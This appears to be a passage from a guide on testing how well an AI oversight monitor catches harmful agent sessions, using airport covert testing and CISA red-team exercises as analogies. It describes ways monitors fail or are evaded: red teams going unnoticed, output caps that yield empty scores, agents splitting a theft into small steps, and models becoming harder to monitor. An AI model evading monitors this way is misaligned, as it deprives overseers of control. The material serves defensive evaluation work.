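The figure came from officials briefed on the results. The official account supports the general picture but doesn't confirm the exact count. The department's inspector general carried out the tests, and the unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), omits both the number of tests and the results. But the inspector general, John Roth (2015), told Congress in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling". He described multiple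 tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and reported consistent results at all of them.

Screeners can do well on routine tests and still fail this one. Threat image projection covers only X-rays of bags. The 2015 audit examined the body scanners that look for objects under passengers' clothes, the scanners' software, and the officers who respond to alarms. A high score on bag images is little evidence of how well any of these work.

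The auditors also tested the checkpoint as a whole. In one case that ABC News described, a machine raised the alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester missed the fake bomb. A test of the machine alone would have counted this as a successful detection. Roth found failures in technology, procedures and human judgment, and some layers of security were "simply missing".

The share of all banned items that get through could be lower than 96%. Passengers who have forgotten about a penknife don't try to hide it, so a checkpoint could find most penknives while missing most of what the testers carried.

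The TSA's own covert tests had produced failures similar to those in the outside test, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. This suggests that the kind of test mattered more than who ran it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later reported that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing process that same year, so outside testers were still useful.

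Roth (2016), *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, counts the 2015 round as one of eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. In another round, DHS OIG (2017) again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. International Airport Review reported that the TSA accepted the findings. DHS OIG kept those results secret too, so the public can't tell whether checkpoints improved in the two years between the audits.

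### Two organisations under the same attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for organisations that ask for them. In August 2026 it published "A Tale of Two SOCs", an advisory about two exercises it ran at the same time. A SOC, or security operations centre, is where analysts read and respond to alerts. CISA's team used similar methods against both organisations, so the two are easier to compare than most red-team targets.

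| | Organization A, in government services | Organization B, a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | The team got into four workstations, and nobody noticed | Analysts isolated three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Next stage | The team carried on from those workstations | The utility gave the team access to a machine so that the exercise could continue |
| How far the team got | Full control of the network, sensitive business systems and cloud services | The same, but analysts detected the team again close to the industrial control systems |

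Organization A detected none of this, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Its software had raised alerts, but Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) explains that the software rated them as low or medium severity and that analysts, overwhelmed by false alarms, didn't act on them. There were thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the real alerts. Analysts dismissed one real alert as false because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system. They also had limited authority to act, and the organisation's several operations centres couldn't see one another's tools.

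The software's maker could count those alerts as hits, but the end-to-end result was zero. A more sensitive product might have made things worse by adding more alerts. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from an information-sharing body for water companies, attributes the utility's better result to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting staff act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget.

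The utility's result depends on which stage of the test you look at. Its analysts caught all three of the first break-ins within 20 minutes. CISA then switched to what it calls an "assume breach" model, as Starks (2026) explains in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. A few people at the utility who knew about the exercise gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-in. The team went on to gain full control of the network and reach every employee's cloud email. Without this second stage, the utility's fast response would have kept the team from finding the weaknesses further inside.

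An earlier exercise, which CISA reported in 2023, had a different kind of second stage. The red team tried to provoke a response from an organisation with mature defences, and still nobody detected it. A company can likewise ask its red team to end an exercise by making its activity more and more obvious, which will show how blatant an attack has to be before anyone reacts.

Outside tests of AI oversight monitors are newer, but in October 2026 Rein and Kaufman, working with the evaluation organisation METR, reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

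### Terms to settle before the first attempt

A red team's result means little unless readers know the conditions the team worked under, so the company should write those conditions into the contract and repeat them in the report.

The company first has to decide how much knowledge and access to give the red team. It could start the team with no inside knowledge, give it an ordinary employee's account, or let it read the monitor's instructions. The right choice depends on which attacker the company is worried about. An AI agent that works on the company's own code may already have access that a stranger would take months to get.

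The red team also needs to see the evidence after each attempt, so that the company doesn't decide alone whether staff noticed it. Otherwise the company might count an attempt as noticed even though an analyst closed the flag as a false alarm. Roth complained of a similar problem in 2015, when the Justice Department took a narrow view of which records inspectors general could see. Roth argued that letting the organisation under audit decide what to disclose is "an inherent conflict of interest". The contract should define "noticed" in advance, for example as a person recognising the activity as harmful and acting on it within a day.

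Real attackers can usually wait longer than a paid team. In CISA's 2023 report, the team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time. CISA begins some exercises with a long covert phase, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay on the network before anyone noticed. A company that can't afford a long exercise should at least record the hours the team spent before its first success, because seven unnoticed attempts out of 12 is a very different result if the first success took three days rather than three months.

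The test should cover the whole chain, from the agent's action to the person who responds. Some limits are sensible, such as a ban on touching customers' data, but the report has to list them, since a real attacker won't respect them. The report also has to give the date and version of the system. Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July 2026 and didn't evaluate changes then in progress, so their findings may not describe the system OpenAI runs now.

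Very few people should know about the exercise beforehand. In 2006 the inspector general ran covert tests of access to secure areas at several US airports. Some airport security directors noticed the undercover tests and told the TSA. Officials there then alerted staff across the country, disclosing the method and a description of one tester, according to Defense Daily. Once staff know what to look for, the test no longer measures how they work on a normal day. At the invented company, the people who review flags shouldn't know, and neither should the monitor's supplier, who could adjust the threshold for the month. The few who do know should be trusted people who can stop the exercise if it threatens real damage.

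The right to publish is harder to settle, because a full report could help the next attacker. Roth accepted that the TSA was justified in classifying the airport results. But secrecy makes it easier to ignore a bad result. After covert tests in 2025, the inspector general sent the homeland security secretary an urgent letter about a finding. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that investigators had received no response five months later, and according to a congressional statement on Capitol Releases, it was unclear whether anyone had addressed the problem.

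CISA's practice is a reasonable compromise. Its 2026 advisory names neither organisation, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes publishing an earlier result in coordination with the organisation tested. A company could agree to publish the number of attempts, the number that went unnoticed, the team's access and time, and the stage at which the defences failed. It can withhold the details of how each attempt worked. The red team should have the right to publish these basic facts even if the company dislikes them, and to correct the company if it quotes them misleadingly.

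### Testing again after repairs

The contract should also pay for the red team to test the monitor again after repairs, because money spent on repairs is poor evidence that they worked. In 2014 the inspector general found that the TSA had not improved its screening of checked baggage since a 2009 report on the same issue, despite spending more than $550 million in the meantime. The TSA also had no process for finding out why equipment failed tests.

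Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated that claim. The patches may well work, but a buyer in this position should record them as reported by the operator and not yet checked by the people who found the problems.

At the invented company, the red team should first repeat the seven attempts that went unnoticed. If staff now notice all seven, the company has fixed the problem for those attempts, but it can't claim to catch 12 out of 12, because its engineers knew what to look for. The team should then get more time to adapt to the repaired system. If it soon succeeds again with a closely related method, the engineers have probably blocked the original attempts without fixing the underlying weakness.

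### Unrealistic access and failed attacks

Organisations that do badly often object that the red team had advantages no real attacker would have. The New American's *TSA Flunks 96 Percent of Undercover Security Tests* reports that in 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, described the department's testers as "super terrorists" who could devise ways around the TSA's procedures. But Roth testified that the testers in the 2015 round were auditors "without any special knowledge or training".

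The objection is sometimes right. If the invented company gave its red team an administrator's password, the seven unnoticed attempts would show what a dishonest administrator could do, but little about what a stranger could do. The solution is to report the stages separately, as CISA did with the water utility. Giving a team inside information can also be a fair substitute for time. A patient attacker might learn over six months what the company tells the team on the first morning, and few companies would pay a red team to spend that long.

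The other common objection is that a failed attack proves little, since the team may have been unskilled, unlucky or short of time. This is largely true. Even if staff had noticed all 12 attempts, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. The next team might also think of an attack the first one didn't.

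An attack can also fail without the monitor catching it. In the exercise CISA reported in 2023, an extra login check kept the red team out of one sensitive system, but the organisation never detected the team. The invented company should record separately whether each attempt reached its goal and whether anyone noticed it. Otherwise, it may credit its monitor with catching attacks that failed for some other reason.

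A red team's failed attempts are more informative when the company has good evidence that the team could have beaten a weaker monitor. To check this, the company can give the team a copy of the monitor with a serious, deliberately added weakness, in a test environment without real data. If the team doesn't find the weakness, its failure against the real monitor is hardly reassuring. If it finds the weakness within a day and then spends a month failing to get past the real monitor, the company has useful evidence of how much effort an attack would take.

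## Compare the results and decide how far to rely on the monitor

The invented company now has six results for one monitor. They range from the supplier's 95% down to the 42% of red-team attempts that staff noticed.

| Result | What it describes | What it can't reveal | Cost | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's claim: 95% | 20 harmful sessions that staff noticed | Misses that no employee noticed | Nothing to the buyer | The supplier, by choosing which cases count |
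| Random sample: about 80%, interval 42–99% | One month's sessions on the list the company sampled | Harm that reviewers don't recognise, or that is too rare to turn up | 10,000 readings, about 830 hours at five minutes each | Reviewers who know the monitor's verdicts, or anyone who redraws the sample after a bad result |
| Two detectors: 80% if their misses are independent | Harmful sessions that at least one of them can catch | Harm that both are blind to | A second detector, and people to check its flags | Whoever picks a second detector much like the first |
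| Planted cases: 95% flagged, 68.5% escalated | 200 written sessions of four kinds | Kinds of harm that nobody planted | Writing the cases and their harmless copies | Whoever writes the cases, or tunes the monitor on them |
| Canaries: nine of ten routes work | Connections, and whether anyone responds | Whether the monitor recognises subtle harm | 300 scripted sessions | Anyone who leaves a route off the list |
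| Red team: 7 of 12 attempts unnoticed | One team's attempts, with its access and time | How often ordinary harm gets through | Weeks of skilled work | Anyone who warns the staff or cuts the team's time short |

The monitor's catch rate is at most 87%, based on what the second detector found, and at least about 42%, based on the random sample. The best single estimate is 80%, if the two detectors' misses are independent.

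The random sample also offers a weak test of that assumption. If both detectors missed 200 further harmful sessions, the monitor's true catch rate would be 57%, it would have missed 300 sessions in total, and a sample of 10,000 should contain about three of them. The company found only one, but the chance of finding one or none would be about 20%, so 57% remains plausible. At a catch rate of 40%, the sample should contain about six misses, and the chance of finding one or none would be below 2%.

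### Why the company shouldn't average the results

The six percentages average 76%, counting "nine of ten routes" as 90%, but that average isn't the monitor's catch rate for anything. It would rise if the company reconnected the tenth route and fall if the red team spent another week repeating a successful attack, though neither would change how well the monitor recognises ordinary harm.

Epidemiologists often have to combine studies that are each flawed in a different way. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, point out that pooling results into one number assumes that the studies all measure the same thing without bias. They recommend comparing methods whose biases are unrelated, and stating beforehand which way each bias is likely to push the result. Agreement between methods is most convincing when their likely biases point in opposite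 directions.

The two estimates of 80% are less reassuring by this standard than they look. The random sample's interval is so wide that almost any other estimate would have fallen within it. Both estimates also rely on the company's reviewers, so if the reviewers fail to recognise some kind of harm, both will be too high. Lawlor and colleagues warn of the same problem when several statistical methods are applied to the same data, because similar answers may only mean that the methods share an error.

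### What the disagreements mean

The monitor did much better on planted sessions (95%) than on real ones (about 80%), probably because the planted ones were too easy.

Makers of COVID-19 antibody tests had a similar problem in 2020. The positive samples available then came from people with confirmed infections and symptoms, some of them in hospital. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, instead used blood from 856 residents of a German county, weighted to match a random sample of the population. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 people whose results on a reference test were borderline. One test's catch rate rose nearly ten percentage points from 85%, another's rose about seven points to 100%, and the best test's rose two points. The results then closely matched the manufacturers' own figures.

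The invented company should therefore plan around the 80%. The planted cases are still useful for comparing versions of the monitor and for finding where flags get lost. If the monitor had done much worse on planted cases than in the random sample, the reason might be that the testers wrote unusually subtle cases, or that the reviewers overlook the same harm as the monitor. The company could find out which by slipping the planted cases the monitor missed into the reviewers' next sample.

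If the monitor does well on a random sample but badly against a red team, that suggests it is weak mainly against opponents who adapt. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attack prompts (76%) that had fooled the first. But in a separate test on related models, an attacker who could see inside both classifiers and tried to fool them together succeeded with 11 of 20 prompts.

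Before settling on that explanation, the company should look at how the seven unnoticed attempts worked. If the red team sent all seven through the disconnected tenth route, avoiding detection took no skill, and the monitor will also miss any mistake an agent makes on that route. The random sample would not have shown this if the company drew it from the monitor's own log, which contains no sessions from the tenth route. In that case, the 80% applies only to the other nine routes. The company should draw the next sample from the agents' own records.

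A monitor can also score canaries properly while failing to score real attacks. Leong found that when the operator caps output length too tightly, some AI monitors use all of it on reasoning and return an empty answer. The software then fills in a default score, which hides the failure. With OpenAI's o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a cap of about 46 tokens (short pieces of text), but harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed about 117 to reach the same rate. A short canary could therefore get a valid score at a cap that leaves most attacks without one. Leong measured this gap on only one model, but any operator can count empty answers and treat them as failures.

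### Where to start

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes choosing complementary methods in advance and interpreting their results together. It concerns psychiatric research, but the advice also suits a company buying a monitor. Before seeing the results, the company should also write down which ones would make it reject the monitor or restrict its agents, because it is easy to find reasons to ignore a bad number afterwards.

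A small buyer should begin with the cheap checks that could rule a monitor out:

1. Ask for the two counts behind the percentage, and who measured them. This takes a few emails.
2. Send canaries through every route for a week, and repair any broken connection before testing further.
3. Plant about 50 harmful sessions based on the company's own incidents and worst fears, with harmless copies. If the monitor catches only 25, its true rate on such cases is probably between 37% and 63%, which is enough to reject a claim of 95%.
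4. Spend the remaining time reading unflagged sessions, some random and some just below the threshold. Ask the supplier for any outside red-team report, including the team's access and hours.

Few buyers of this size will be able to tell a 90% catch rate from a 95% one, but they can still find out whether a monitor is disconnected or misses half of the cases they care about.

A large developer should also start with coverage, and then sample unflagged sessions continuously. Next, it should add a second detector that uses different evidence, because the cases this detector catches and the misses found in the sample show testers what to plant. The developer can then run planted cases through the whole pipeline and publish the measures that GovAI recommends. It should repair the known faults before bringing in an outside red team, or the team will spend expensive weeks rediscovering them.

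Independent evaluators can help before that stage. Under a proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn, they would work inside the developer and test the monitors' coverage and detection. They would also test whether the monitors themselves can be trusted, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### From a catch rate to a decision

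A catch rate is easier to judge when converted to a number of misses. If 500 harmful sessions occur in a month, the expected number of misses is 500 × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose the invented company can clean up after most misses in an hour, but one miss in 500 leaks customer records. Suppose also that the company could add an access control that stops nine in ten of those leaks.

| Catch rate | Misses a month | Chance of a leak within a year | With the access control |
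|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 45% | 6% |
| 80% | 100 | 91% | 21% |
| 57% | 215 | 99% | 40% |

At a catch rate of 80%, the company would probably have a leak within a year. Even if the supplier's figure were right, the chance would be nearly even. Adding the access control reduces that chance more than raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% does. If misses only needed tidying up, 100 misses a month would take 100 hours, and a better monitor might not be worth its price.

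The table assumes that the access control works as well on sessions the monitor misses as on those it catches. But an agent that hides a theft from the monitor by splitting it into small steps may get past the access control the same way. The table also assumes 500 harmful sessions throughout so that the rates can be compared. In the month the company examined, a catch rate of 57% would mean 300 misses, not the 215 calculated from 500 sessions.

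The company still needs to decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before it sees the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through this for an invented AI assistant. It converts a verbal risk level, such as "high", into a numerical threshold for expected harm, then uses tests of the safeguards to argue that the assistant stays below it. Most companies will find the harm per miss hardest to estimate, since one severe case can outweigh hundreds of trivial ones. If they can't estimate it, they can at least work out how high it would have to be to change their decision.

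Given these results, the company can keep the monitor as one safeguard against ordinary mistakes. Before it pays for a better model, it should reconnect the tenth route and repair the filters, which dropped more of the planted sessions than the monitor missed. The expected number of misses is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform against skilled opponents, so the company should assume that a determined attempt by one will succeed and should limit what an agent can reach, especially customer records.

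It should also report the number of harmful sessions it finds as a minimum. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does this when it reports cheating by AI models in its tests. It checked its monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much the monitor missed, and still presents its counts as lower bounds.

### When a figure expires

A catch rate describes one version of a monitor, watching particular agents in particular traffic. The company should measure it again when any of these changes.

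Any change to the monitor's instructions, threshold, filters or output cap makes it a new version, even if the underlying model stays the same. The company can run the old and new versions on the same planted cases, as long as the supplier hasn't seen those cases.

A new agent can lower the catch rate of an unchanged monitor, for example by writing down less of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, warns that the ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning may be fragile when training methods, data or scale change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

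Traffic changes when the company adds a product or customers, or when attackers change their methods, and a monitor's performance can then fall sharply. *PulseGuard* (2026), for example, retested a deepfake detector whose makers had reported a score of 99.9% on older face-swap videos. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing would score 50%. On recent fakes of people talking, the detector scored 57.6%, and it did no better than chance on fakes from three of the seven programs used to make them. The software that located faces also worked poorly on turned heads, so the detector itself caused only part of the drop.

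Retraining can help a detector keep up with new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed ten months of attempts to get AI models to break their safety rules. A detector trained on human labels for the first month and on its own verdicts after that did as well as one trained on human labels throughout. But each retraining produces a new version of the detector, so the company has to keep testing.

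The company's random sample would be slow to reveal a decline. If the number of misses doubled from 100 to 200 a month, a monthly sample of 10,000 would contain about two misses instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year, the samples would contain about 24 misses instead of 12, but combining the months gives a single catch rate only if the monitor, agents and traffic have stayed the same.

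### Alarms for changed traffic

Leong points out that a monitor produces no error message when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The labels that would reveal the drop may arrive weeks later or never, so some researchers have built alarms that work without labels.

Leong's alarm compares a classifier's latest scores with its scores from a period when the classifier was known to work. In 86.8% of test runs, the alarm went off after a change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated the alarm. Most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the alarm showed that the traffic had changed, not that the classifier had got worse.

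Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, aim more directly at errors. Their method works in three steps:

1. A small model called a probe reads the classifier's internal activity and estimates the probability that its verdict is wrong. There is one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" lets harm through and a wrong "unsafe" blocks something harmless.
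2. The system counts how many verdicts look doubtful and compares the count with the rate in normal traffic.
3. When the excess has built up past a set limit, an alarm goes off, and the operator labels fresh cases to find out what has changed and refit the probes.

The test of the alarm used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ten kinds of harm that were not in the probes' training data. In each of 100 attack runs, the share of attack items rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100, at a median attack share of 11.5%, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic (15.6%). A simpler alarm that only compared the classifier's scores also went off in all 100 attack runs, at a slightly later median of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. An operator who only wants a warning might reasonably choose the simpler one.

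The probes can also help with repairs. In a related experiment, refitting them restored performance to within five percentage points of the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels per case. An AI model supplied the labels, so performance here means the classifier's agreement with that model's reading of the policy.

These results don't show that either alarm would work at the invented company. About 0.05% of its sessions are harmful, so a tenfold rise would bring the share only to 0.5%, far below 11.5%. An alarm might detect a smaller share over a million sessions than over 19,000, but Sandoval and Topcu didn't test that. They also simulated the changes, and their probes need access to the classifier's internal activity, which a supplier may not give.

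An alarm can also come to treat harm as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks in which each successful repair added the latest kind of harm to what the system treated as normal traffic. Two of the series ended with an attack that set off no alarm. Only an alarm prompted new labels, so nobody could tell whether those attacks had done any harm. A company with such an alarm should therefore keep reading random samples even when the alarm is silent.
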